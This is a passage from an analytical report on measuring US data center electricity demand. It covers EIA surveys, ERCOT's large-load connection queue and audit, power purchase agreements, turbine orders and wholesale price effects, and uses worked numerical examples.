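Other researchers estimate consumption site by site. A Harvard-led study found that 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that big technology companies use, consumed 82 TWh in the twelve months from May 2024. That was 1.8% of US consumption, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25*. The study's total is less than half of the Berkeley estimate for 2023, largely because it leaves out thousands of smaller sites, so plotting the two estimates as one series would falsely show a sharp fall in demand.

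The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. It projects that they will use 1,000 TWh in 2030. This implies growth of nearly 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025, and would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in world electricity use.

The US and world projections are hard to reconcile. US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, a little over two-fifths of the world data-center total for 2024. If they used 649 TWh in 2030 and the world total were 1,000 TWh, the US share would be almost two-thirds. Either data centers will become surprisingly concentrated in the United States, or at least one projection is far off.

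Utilities could measure much of the electricity that data centers use, since they know which of their large customers are data centers. Ireland's statistics office already identifies data centers in the country's meter records. Data centers use around 20% of Ireland's metered electricity, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*.

### EIA's attempts to count data centers

EIA first tried to survey one type of data center in 2024, when it used emergency powers to question cryptocurrency miners. Kearney reported for Reuters that EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

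The agency has since moved more cautiously. In March 2026, it launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the pilots would test questions for a mandatory national survey, including questions about power that data centers generate themselves (EIA, 2026). It also planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. EIA does not treat the answers as official statistics, and they could not produce a national total because participation is voluntary and each company may describe only one site.

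On November 27, EIA proposed the national survey. It would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of designed computing capacity, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA would run it every year from 2027, ask about the previous year, and publish only combined figures. The proposal does not settle whether companies must answer, although EIA had told Warren that it planned a mandatory survey. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

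Congress may have provided another way to measure data center demand. It passed a bill on December 1 that would require EIA to add computing sites to its annual utility survey, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). Utilities would report how much electricity they sell to data centers, and data centers would report how much they use. The difference would show how much electricity data centers generate for themselves.

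Both surveys would be too slow to give an early warning, so their main value would be as a benchmark. Once analysts knew how much electricity data centers used in one full year, they could correct their models and make better estimates from chip sales and monthly figures.

### Weather and other causes of growth

If data centers account for 6% of national demand and their consumption grows 25% in a year, they add 1.5 percentage points to national growth (0.06 × 25%). EIA forecasts that growth for the whole power sector will slow by the same amount, from 2.7% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2027, even though it expects commercial demand to keep rising.

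Weather can produce swings of this size because one unusual season affects two years' growth rates. If demand has an underlying growth rate of 2% and a hot summer raises one year's consumption by 1%, growth that year is about 3%. If the next summer is normal, growth falls to about 1%, even though the underlying rate is still 2%.

The following examples use 4,390 TWh as the national total. The size of each change is an assumption for illustration.

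| Change in one year | Electricity added | Effect on national growth |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, with 6% of demand, grow 25% | 66 TWh | 1.5 points |
| Cooling, with 10% of demand, rises 10% in a hot summer | 44 TWh | 1.0 point |
| Crypto mining, with 1% of demand, grows 50% | 22 TWh | 0.5 points |
| A new aluminum smelter makes 600,000 tonnes | 9 TWh | 0.2 points |
| A million homes switch to electric heating, using 5,000 kWh each | 5 TWh | 0.1 points |
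| Drivers add a million electric cars, using 2,700 kWh each | 2.7 TWh | 0.06 points |

Electric cars and electric heating add demand too slowly to be mistaken for a sudden surge from data centers. Raising annual growth in US electricity demand by one percentage point would take about 16 million more electric cars in one year, roughly as many as all the new cars Americans buy annually. Over a decade, however, electric cars and heating could add as much demand as data centers. Factories can add demand more suddenly, but utilities report most of it as industrial sales, which makes it easier to separate from data center demand.

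Crypto mining is harder to deal with because it is counted in the same commercial figures as AI and nobody has measured it well. In early 2024, EIA estimated that miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. That range is wider than the 1.5 points that data centers add in the example. Some mining companies have also converted their sites to AI computing. When a miner replaces its machines with AI chips of the same total power, AI compute grows while metered electricity use stays the same.

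Several years of data help to separate data center growth from the effects of weather. A hot summer's extra demand disappears the next year, while a sector that grows 25% a year adds more demand each year. In the example, data centers add 1.5% of the original national total in the first year, 1.9% in the second and 2.3% in the third. Adjusting for temperature, as Cicala did for Europe in 2020, separates the two effects sooner, but showing that demand has left its old trend requires a formal statistical test.

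### Behind-the-meter generation

Some data centers generate power on site, usually because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. A developer can build a large data center in 18 to 24 months, but new high-voltage lines often take 7 to 10 years, according to the Belfer Center. Many of these sites still use the grid as a backup.

Which figures include this power depends largely on whether the site has a grid connection.

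| Statistic | Site with its own plant and a grid connection | Site with no grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Utility sales | Includes only what the site buys | Misses it |
| Hourly grid demand | Includes the plant's output only if the balancing authority measures it | Misses it |
| EIA's power plant surveys | Include plants of 1 MW or more | Miss it |
| EIA's proposed data center survey | Should include it | Should include it |

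The power plant surveys also give some advance notice because they cover planned plants as well as existing ones. A developer who expects to start a grid-connected gas plant within five years should report it.

No official figure shows how much behind-the-meter capacity data centers have or plan, but EIA's national totals give a rough idea of its scale. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025) lists utility sales separately from "direct use", which is mostly electricity that factories and other businesses generate for themselves. The November 2026 outlook puts generation by all producers at 4,539 TWh, about 150 TWh more than generation by the power sector alone. The gap was also about 150 TWh in 2025, but it should have widened if data centers were rapidly moving to their own plants.

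But this evidence is weak. If an outside company owns the turbines and sells their output to the data center, EIA may count them in the power sector. Sites with no grid connection appear in neither total.

The power that data centers generate for themselves could soon be large enough to matter. A 1 GW data center that made all its own power would keep about 7 TWh a year out of utility sales, or 0.16% of the national total. With ten such sites, the missing share would be 1.6%, more than all the growth EIA forecasts for 2027. The error would also grow when accurate figures are most needed, because developers have the strongest reason to build their own plants when demand is outrunning the grid.

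National gas figures are unlikely to reveal electricity generated on site. At an assumed efficiency of 35%, the turbines for a 1 GW site would burn about 0.18 billion cubic feet of gas a day, less than 0.2% of the 109 billion a day that EIA expected the country to produce in 2026. Weather has much larger effects. In December 2025, EIA raised its forecast of that month's gas use in homes and businesses by 6% because of the cold. Local evidence is better, since interstate pipelines publish the deliveries they schedule at individual points each day, and air permits list the turbines a site may run, though not how much it runs them.

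### Data centers abroad

An American company can also place its computing in another country. A data center complex abroad with 5 GW of capacity and a load factor of 0.8 would use about 35 TWh a year, equal to 0.8% of US power-sector generation, and none of it would appear in US electricity statistics. If the company used that computing to sell services at home, US output could grow while US electricity intensity fell. In the host country, electricity use would rise with little matching growth in output.

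World totals avoid this problem, but they are published only once a year and depend on the same kinds of estimates as national totals. Hourly and monthly figures from the main host countries would be available sooner. There are few such countries, since developing economies other than China have less than 10% of the world's data center capacity, according to the IEA.

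## Requests to connect data centers to the grid

Connection requests can come years before metered demand, but they are much easier to inflate. By summer 2026, customers had asked to connect about 474 GW of large loads to the main Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. The large loads already running there peaked at about 4 GW in June.

### From application to load

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a grid operator, classes any customer of 75 MW or more as a large load. A developer first tells the local utility how much power it wants, where and by when. ERCOT then adds the project to its interconnection queue, often with minimal information, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

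The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and ERCOT reviews the study. The developer also supplies a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would behave during a disturbance such as a sudden drop in voltage. The developer then provides financial security, a guarantee such as a letter of credit. *ERCOT Update* (2026), by ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas, gives the amount as $50,000 per megawatt.

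The developer then signs an agreement and helps pay for the equipment the utility must build. Before the site can start up, ERCOT checks that the grid would remain stable with it running and gives approval to energize.

| Step | What the developer provides | Approximate cost for a 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Size, location and date | Staff time |
| Study | Engineering data and a dynamic model | A study fee, up to $100,000 in Ohio |
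| Security | A financial guarantee | $25 million in Texas, at risk but not necessarily spent |
| Agreement | Payment toward lines and substations, orders for equipment | Varies widely by site |
| Approval to energize | A site ready to take power | Much of the construction budget |
| Observed load | Running computers | $175 million a year for electricity |

The last figure assumes a load factor of 0.8 and a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Even the $25 million guarantee is less than 0.4% of the $7 billion that EPRI cites for xAI's Memphis cluster.

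### Why developers file so many requests

A few years ago, the data center company Flexential could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year. Its chief innovation officer told Latitude Media that it now asks utilities for their plans five to seven years ahead and negotiates with several at once to see which can deliver first. An early request can also secure a better place in line. According to The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*, a company that waits until it has financed a project may end up behind a speculative request made two years earlier.

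Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility commissioner, told Utility Dive that developers file requests because a place in the queue costs less than the expected value of being able to use it. For example, suppose a developer wants one data center, each request has an independent 30% chance of winning a timely connection, and that connection is worth $50 million in profit. The first request is worth $15 million (0.3 × $50 million). The second matters only if the first fails, so it is worth $10.5 million. The value falls by 30% with each further request, to about $102,000 for the fifteenth, so if each request costs $100,000, the developer should file 15 requests to build one data center.

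Different companies can also request connections for the same project. If a technology company invites bids for a 200 MW site and three developers each request a connection to support their bids, 600 MW of requests enter the queue for one 200 MW project.

Companies can request more grid connections than they will use without being dishonest. Astrid Atkinson, who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, estimates that utilities receive at least five to ten requests for every data center that gets built. Her company sells tools to utilities with this problem, but she also worked at Google, and she says that even experienced companies such as Google and Microsoft propose several times more projects than they are likely to need.

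A 2025 Texas law directs regulators to make large customers disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, according to Latitude Media. A company that files in both Texas and Ohio would still appear twice in a national total.

### What the Texas queue contains

The Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. In March 2026 the total jumped by 172 GW, but about 140 GW of that came from 137 submissions that ERCOT added at the same time, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a dataset compiled from ERCOT's slides. An analyst who saw only the monthly totals could have mistaken this administrative backlog for a sudden surge in demand.

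The figures that ERCOT (2026) published in April show how little of the queue had advanced.

| Stage in April 2026 | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 GW | 72.0% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 GW | 21.0% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 4.9% |
| Approved to energize but not running | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Observed running | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 GW | 100% |

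The first group also includes capacity that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve, as ERCOT (2026) explains in its June overview. "Observed" load is the sum of each customer's highest demand ever, even if those peaks came in different years. The sum of each approved customer's highest demand during June was 3,966 MW, and average demand would be lower still.

Most of the requests in the total are too recent to have produced a working data center, and most of the capacity now running came from requests that developers filed years ago, when the queue was much smaller. The 1.3% figure is therefore not the share of requests that succeed.

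Suppose customers request 10 GW in the first year, the amount doubles each year, and every project starts running four years after its request. In the fifth year, requests total 310 GW and 10 GW is running. Only 3% of the requested capacity is running, although every project will succeed.

Analysts must follow one year's requests until developers have built or abandoned each project to measure a completion rate, and little such data is public. GridUnity, which sells queue-management software, told Latitude Media that nearly 30% of 2024 applications to one of the largest US utilities had been canceled, a count that excludes any later cancellations. The database Interconnection.fyi shows 162 withdrawals among 521 public requests since 1996, but many withdrawn and completed projects have disappeared from the public records it uses.

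### Batch Zero and the governor's audit

ERCOT used to review large loads one at a time, so two projects could each look feasible while relying on the same spare capacity in a power line. Under Batch Zero, a process that took effect in July 2026, ERCOT studies qualifying projects together and assigns each one a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. The most advanced projects, called "base loads", have already been studied enough, and ERCOT will allocate the remaining capacity among the others.

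Vegas gave the Texas Senate a preliminary count from July 28. It adds up to about 498 GW, more than the 474 GW ERCOT reported for June.

| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, type not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible for an allocation | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Excluded for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
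| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

More than half of the requested capacity did not meet a basic test of preparation. The 65 GW of base load equals about three-quarters of the grid's record demand, so many of these projects will probably come online late or not at all. On average, base loads are about half the size of projects without a qualifying study. Developers may ask for more than they need while a request requires little commitment, or newer data centers may be larger.

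To qualify as a base load, some developers only had to attest that they had ordered equipment, hired contractors and found a customer. ERCOT planned to check a sample of these statements later. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking connections before any more could proceed.

ERCOT (2026) responded by pausing approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of at least 75 MW. It is auditing these projects by asking for evidence such as purchase orders, contracts and proof of security, and it plans to inspect some sites. Projects that fail the audit or do not respond will lose their place in Batch Zero. ERCOT sent utilities conditional classifications on September 3 (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026), but these depend on the outcome of the audit.

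ERCOT plans to file two reports on December 10, a week before Texas regulators meet. One will cover eligibility for Batch Zero, and the other effects on communities, including data centers and mines between 25 and 75 MW. In April there were 157 of these medium-sized projects, totaling about 8.8 GW, none of them in the large-load queue.

A high failure rate would not necessarily mean that most projects were speculative. The governor's letter also covers tax incentives, water, noise and traffic, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), and answers on those topics reveal little about whether a company will build. A failure to respond is not good evidence that a project is fake either, because most Texas data center operators ignored earlier state requests to report water use, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s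 Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The most useful result would be the amount of capacity that lacked equipment orders, a customer or security.

The audit itself affects the electricity data. When it began, 17 large loads with a combined planned peak of 6.6 GW needed only ERCOT's final approval. That is more than all the large load ERCOT had ever observed running, although these sites would take about five years to reach full demand. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If observed load in Texas levels off in late 2026, the pause will be at least part of the reason.

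### What happens when requests cost more

Utilities elsewhere have tried to remove speculative requests by charging for them. After Ohio introduced study fees of up to $100,000, AEP Ohio's pipeline of data center projects fell by more than half. Developers who dropped a request to avoid the fee must have valued that request at less than $100,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a data center. But the fee may not explain the whole decline, because Ohio regulators also approved a rule requiring large customers to sign 12-year contracts before a utility invests in new equipment for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026) reports that Google was the first company to accept those terms.

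After Exelon, which owns utilities in the eastern United States, demanded more collateral, its pipeline of "high-probability" data center projects fell by 40%, from about 18 GW to 11 GW. Exelon had already screened these projects for their chance of success, so a utility's "high probability" label is weak evidence that a project will go ahead.

A shrinking pipeline can also make false demand look larger than it was. In the earlier example, if the developer risked $5 million on each request instead of $100,000, it would file 4 requests instead of 15. That is 73% fewer requests, but the chance of winning at least one connection would fall only from more than 99% to 76%. Some projects may also move to places with looser rules. Higher costs are hardest on small developers, even those with sound plans, because they have less money to tie up while they wait.

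Minimum payments give developers a reason to request a realistic amount of power, whereas study fees only discourage extra requests. Dominion proposed charging data centers in Virginia for at least 60% of the demand in their contracts, and Appalachian Power proposed 80%. A customer that contracted for 500 MW and used only 200 MW would pay for 300 MW under Dominion's proposal and 400 MW under Appalachian Power's. Long-term power purchase agreements also commit money.

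A data center's opening date can remain uncertain after the contract is signed. AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 in its first-quarter 2026 results, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. In ERCOT's April count, only 22 GW in the entire queue had met planning requirements and was waiting for approval to energize. AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources.

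### How accurate load forecasts have been

Utilities and grid operators turn requests into forecasts of demand, and the results can look like evidence of a takeoff. In a preliminary forecast in April, ERCOT projected that demand would grow from 85,508 MW in 2026 to 367,790 MW in 2032, or about 28% a year. That is close to the 27% growth in energy use in the earlier example of explosive growth, but ERCOT said the forecast was probably too high.

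Past forecasts also give reason for doubt. A 2018 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, cited by Utility Dive, compared forecasts from the mid-2000s with later demand at 12 western US utilities and found that most had overestimated growth. The 2008 recession probably explains some of the error, but utilities also have a financial reason to be optimistic about demand, since regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build.

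Forecasts from the late 1990s failed for a different reason. The forecasters correctly expected a computing boom but greatly underestimated improvements in efficiency. The energy economist Severin Borenstein says that computer use rose twentyfold while the electricity it required less than doubled.

Many utilities now discount data center requests when forecasting demand. EPRI surveyed 25 large utilities in September 2024, including ten where data center requests equaled at least half of current peak demand. None of those ten expected data centers to account for more than 35% of peak demand within five years. About 30% of utilities accepted the requested size but assumed that demand would build up gradually. Another 30% reduced the requested size according to how advanced the project was.

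These different methods make regional totals hard to interpret. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents electricity customers, found that utilities in PJM, the largest US grid, used widely varying standards to decide which data centers to include. PJM's total could therefore rise because one utility loosened its standard, even if developers planned no new data centers.

If forecasters discount connection requests too heavily, their low forecasts can delay real projects, because new lines and power plants take years to build. The resulting lack of load would then seem to confirm the forecasts.

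### Discounting a queue

A better estimate weights each request by its chance of success:

expected load = sum of (requested MW × chance of completion × load factor)

Analysts estimate when the load will arrive by adding up the projects due by each date. The load factor here applies to requested capacity, which often exceeds what a site will need because developers ask for enough power to cover peaks and then add a margin.

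Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025), which Amazon's cloud business commissioned, examines data center developers' requests for 44 GW of grid connections in Australia. Grid companies judged 14 GW unlikely to proceed, and stricter tests of evidence and a search for duplicates reduced the rest to 7.9 GW. At a load factor of 48%, those projects would draw an average of 3.8 GW. Oxford Economics expected existing sites to absorb some of the new demand, so its final estimate was 2.8 GW, about 6% of the original requests.

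The table below applies the formula to the Texas queue as of April 2026. The chances and dates are illustrative assumptions, and the load factor is 0.5.

| Stage | Requested | Chance of completion | Running by | Expected average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved but not running | 3.2 GW | 90% | 2027 | 1.4 GW |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 50% | 2028 | 5.5 GW |
| Under review | 93.7 GW | 15% | 2030 | 7.0 GW |
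| No study submitted | 321 GW | 3% | 2032 | 4.8 GW |
| Total | 439.9 GW | | | 18.8 GW |

The expected load is about 4% of the requested capacity. Texas generated an average of about 66 GW in June 2026, so adding 18.8 GW by 2032 would raise that average by about 29%, or a little over 4% a year. That pace would strain the grid, but it is far below the 28% a year in ERCOT's preliminary forecast.

The total depends heavily on the projects ERCOT knows least about. It would rise to 30 GW if 10% of the projects without a study succeeded instead of 3%, and fall to about 15.6 GW if only 1% did. The projects' chances of success are also linked, because a fall in AI investment would cancel many of them at once. Some requests are alternatives to each other, so the success of one makes others less likely.

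ERCOT considered estimating these chances from the share of earlier computing projects that had started on time, but recommended relying on projects that qualify for Batch Zero instead. A historical rate would be based on actual results, but few large AI sites are old enough to provide a long record.

### Following the late stages

Changes in advanced projects are more informative than the size of the whole queue. Between March and June 2026, the Texas queue grew by 16%, from about 410 GW to 474 GW. The capacity with approval to energize fell from 9,042 MW to 8,926 MW, and the monthly peak of approved loads, which reflects the load actually running, rose by only about 2%, from 3,883 MW to 3,966 MW.

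The next projects suggest much faster growth. Each quarter, ERCOT tests the grid's stability with the large loads due to start up several months later. It expected the August assessment to include six loads totaling about 2.0 GW, with startup planned for early 2027. Another 17, totaling 6.9 GW, could qualify for the November assessment and start in the second quarter of that year. With the 6.6 GW that was waiting for final approval when the audit began, the total is 15.4 GW, almost four times June's observed peak.

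If all of them opened and took five years to reach full demand, they would add about 3.1 GW of capacity a year. At a load factor of 0.5, average load would rise by about 1.5 GW a year, or 2.3% of Texas generation in June. That would be very rapid growth for data centers, but growth in total electricity use could still be consistent with an ordinary investment boom.

These comparisons work only while the rules for classifying projects stay the same. Batch Zero and the audit both changed which projects count as advanced, so a fall in the queue between July and December could reflect stricter tests rather than weaker demand. Visible construction and permit applications can provide a separate check. In Pennsylvania, developers have proposed more than 100 data centers but sought permits for only 20.

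The December audit could give Texas its first broad count of projects that have shown proof of equipment orders, contracts and security. To measure growth, ERCOT would need to repeat that count using the same tests, but it plans to start the next batch around June 2027 under new entry requirements.

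## Power contracts, equipment orders and prices

A company that expects to need electricity for decades can sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. A PPA commits the company to spending far more than a connection request does, but companies also sign PPAs for reasons largely unrelated to new demand.

### How a power purchase agreement works

A power purchase agreement (PPA) sets its own length, the price and the date when delivery must start. Many run for 10 to 20 years at a fixed price or one that rises on a schedule. The buyer may take a fixed number of megawatts or, as with most wind and solar farms, a share of whatever the plant produces. Banks lend more readily to a plant with a guaranteed buyer, so some plants go ahead only because they have a PPA.

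Under a physical PPA, the seller delivers power to an agreed point on the grid, and the buyer or its electricity supplier takes it from there. A financial PPA involves no delivery. The plant sells its power on the wholesale market, the data center buys from its usual supplier, and the two companies settle the difference in price:

payment to the plant's owner = output × (contract price − market price)

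Suppose a financial PPA sets a price of $50 per MWh for a wind farm that produces 200,000 MWh a year. If the market price averages $35 over the year, the buyer pays the owner $3 million, and if it averages $70, the owner pays the buyer $4 million. A company can sign such a contract with a wind farm in Texas while all its data centers are in Virginia, so the contract is poor evidence of where or when the company will use electricity.

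### How much a contract commits

In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 1,121 MW of nuclear power from the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years, according to Bird & Bird's *Corporate PPA Trends in the Global Market 2025/26*. At an average of 92% of full output, that capacity would produce about 9 TWh a year. If the price were $70 per megawatt-hour, Meta would pay $630 million a year, or $12.6 billion over the 20 years. Texas requires a financial guarantee of $56 million for a connection of the same size.

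Meta's real exposure is smaller, because it could resell power it did not need. If the market price were $40, Meta would lose $30 on each megawatt-hour, or $270 million a year. That is a large sum, but a company that buys too many chips is in a worse position, because chips lose their resale value within a few years. A chip order is therefore better evidence of confidence in AI than a PPA of the same size.

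Exit clauses reduce the commitment further. Many PPAs let the buyer leave without penalty if the plant misses a deadline or fails to get its permits or grid connection, and some let the buyer leave at any time for a fee. If a company can cancel a $12.6 billion contract by paying $200 million, it has committed only $200 million. Companies rarely publish these terms.

### How far ahead contracts run

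Large deals differ widely in how soon the power is due. The companies gave the dates below when they announced the deals or sought approval.

| Deal | Size | Agreed | Power due | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Constellation, existing nuclear plant at Clinton | 1,121 MW | June 2025 | June 2027 | 2 years |
| Microsoft and Constellation, restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island | 835 MW | September 2024 | 2028 | About 4 years |
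| Meta and the utility Entergy, three new gas plants in Louisiana | About 2,260 MW | August 2025 (state approval) | 2028–29 | 3–4 years |
| Google and Kairos Power, advanced reactors | 500 MW | October 2024 | 2030–35 | 5–11 years |

Contracts give less advance notice of new consumption than these gaps suggest. A data center takes two to three years to build, according to *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*, a Power Magazine commentary by an executive at the data center company Flexential. A data center that opens before its power plant must use other electricity in the meantime, so the contract may precede consumption by only a year or two.

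A company can even sign a contract to cover electricity use that has already begun. S&P Global estimates that data centers used roughly 270 TWh in 2025 and bought about 180 TWh of clean energy through PPAs. Companies that have promised to match all their electricity use with clean energy could therefore keep signing contracts for years without opening another data center.

The Clinton deal is also a weaker signal because it mostly reassigns output from a plant that has run since 1987. The contract starts in June 2027 because an Illinois subsidy for the plant ends then, so the date doesn't indicate when a data center will open. The Louisiana gas plants are better evidence because Entergy is building them to serve a particular Meta site. That arrangement doesn't appear in lists of PPAs because it is a utility service contract.

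### Contract volumes and prices

Corporations announced power purchase agreements for 55.9 GW of clean power worldwide in 2025, about 10% less than in 2024 and the first fall in nearly a decade, according to BloombergNEF (2026). Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 49% of the total, or about 27 GW. Corporate clean energy deals in North America fell 21% to 24 GW, according to S&P Global.

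The Clean Energy Buyers Association, an American trade group, instead counted 2025 as a record year for the United States, as PV Tech's *US companies bought record amount of clean energy in 2025* reports. The trackers probably count different sets of deals. An analyst could therefore report either rising or falling demand for the same year, depending on the tracker.

Gigawatts are also a poor unit for comparing power contracts, because a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces about 8 TWh a year, while a gigawatt of solar produces around 2 TWh. The trade group counted just over 5 GW of nuclear contracts in 2025, which would supply as much energy as about 20 GW of solar. If buyers move from solar to nuclear, the total in gigawatts can fall while the energy they have bought rises.

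Tax rules also distort the timing of power contracts. Under a US law passed in July 2025, new wind and solar projects lose their tax credits unless they began construction by July 4, 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Such a deadline encourages companies to sign early and can leave a gap in new deals afterward, even if demand for power hasn't changed. S&P Global found that legislative changes had led to fewer deals and shorter contracts in the United States.

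The four technology companies' share of North American PPAs rose from 76% in late 2025 to 90% in early 2026. They may have been buying faster, or others may have been buying less. The trade group found that the number of companies signing deals fell 40% in 2025, which at least partly supports the second explanation. With so few buyers left, a change of strategy at one company can also shift the total.

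Most contract prices are private, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay $110–115 per megawatt-hour for power from Three Mile Island. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) forecasts an average wholesale price of $48 outside Texas in 2027, less than half as much. Microsoft presumably agreed to pay extra for clean, round-the-clock power at a stable price, so the premium reflects more than its need for electricity.

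### Gas turbine orders

Clean-energy pledges cannot explain orders for gas turbines, which have grown much faster than power purchase agreements. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had 62 GW of turbines on order or reserved in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 116 GW by June 2026. Jaffe (2026), a writer for the energy training company EUCI, puts the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and at 35 GW of large turbines for Mitsubishi. The three companies' totals add up to about 220 GW, roughly seven times the capacity of all the AI data centers running in late 2025.

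Firm orders make up less than half of GE Vernova's total. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations, for which customers pay a fee to hold a place in the production schedule. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. It also turned 10 GW of existing reservations into firm orders, which is good evidence that many of those customers intend to build.

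GE Vernova expects its output to reach 20 GW a year in 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily, the company will take until early 2031 to deliver everything now on its books. Jaffe reports that it is already offering delivery in 2031. A turbine order can therefore precede electricity consumption by five years, but part of that lead is time spent waiting in the queue. When turbines were easier to get, a buyer could have ordered much later and had power on the same date.

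Long waits encourage customers to order more than they need. A developer that wants one 500 MW plant may reserve turbines from two manufacturers and keep whichever set comes first, just as developers file several connection requests for one data center. Adding up the three backlogs would count that plant twice. The customer loses its reservation fee on the other set, but the fee may be small compared with the cost of a year's delay to a data center worth billions of dollars.

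Data centers are also only one source of demand. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) partly attribute the shortage to the replacement of old coal plants and the Middle East's move from oil to gas. Some of GE Vernova's latest customers are in Brazil and Qatar.

Plant costs have risen with the backlog. Lahvis and colleagues found that efficient new gas plants due in 2026 and 2027 cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt. By early 2026, some estimates for later plants had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt. At that price, the power plant for a 1 GW data center would cost about $3 billion, much less than the data center's chips.

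Manufacturers' investments may be more informative than their backlogs. GE Vernova plans to raise output by half between 2026 and 2030, or about 11% a year. Lahvis and colleagues report that all three manufacturers are cautious about expanding because they overbuilt in past booms. These companies know their customers better than outside analysts do, and they are not investing as if demand for power plants will grow 30% a year. But new factories and their suppliers take years to expand, so output could grow slowly even if manufacturers expect demand to grow quickly.

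### Transformers and fuel cells

A data center needs transformers to lower the voltage of the power it receives, even if the grid has electricity to spare. In mid-2025, the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years. Utility Dive reports that data centers ordered $900 million of grid equipment from GE Vernova in the first nine months of 2025, twice the monthly rate of 2024, when orders for the full year were $600 million.

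Utilities and factories also order transformers, so a long wait isn't enough to tell who is driving demand. Orders from data centers are better evidence, but they can still be misleading because a company may stock up on standard equipment before it has chosen a site.

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it, and manufacturers can deliver them much faster than large turbines. In July 2025, Bloom Energy said it could supply power for an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. An order filled this quickly gives less warning but leaves the customer less time to change its plans. The maximum size of a deal can be much larger than the first order. In 2024, the utility American Electric Power agreed to buy up to 1 GW of Bloom's fuel cells, but its initial order was for 100 MW.

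### When supply cannot keep up

When the grid has no spare capacity, unmet demand shows up in prices instead of metered load. How far prices rise depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to them. For small changes, economists use this approximation:

change in price = shift in demand ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The supply response is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises 1%, and the demand response is the percentage by which customers cut their use. Suppose customers want 5% more electricity at the old price and the demand response is 0.2. With a supply response of 1, price and consumption both rise about 4%. With a supply response of 0.05, the price rises 20% and consumption only 1%. An analyst who looked only at metered consumption would see a slowdown in the second case, although demand increased by the same amount in both.

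Steep price rises could also hold back the AI industry, according to *AI Needs More Abundant Power Supplies to Keep Driving Economic Growth*, an International Monetary Fund blog post by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025).

EIA estimated how wholesale power prices would change if demand in the main data center regions grew 50% faster than it forecast while the supply of power plants stayed the same. The average price in 2027 would be $37 per megawatt-hour (79%) higher in Texas, but only $2.60 (4%) higher in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Texas has few links to other grids, while PJM can import power and run its coal plants more. The size of a price jump therefore depends as much on the local grid as on the amount of new demand.

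High prices can also hide AI's growth within total consumption. If they lead some factories to close or use less power while data centers expand, total load may hardly change. A 10 MW factory in PJM could see its monthly capacity charge rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to an estimate Utility Dive quotes.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM pays power plants for the energy they produce and for being available when demand is highest. It buys this availability, called capacity, in auctions held before the year it needs the plants. The price is in dollars per megawatt per day.

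PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand, which includes utilities' estimates of load from new data centers. It adds a reserve and draws up a demand curve, which sets how much it will pay for each quantity of capacity. Plant owners then submit offers. Almost every plant, old or new, gets the same price, set where supply meets demand, so a small increase in the forecast can raise payments to all of them.

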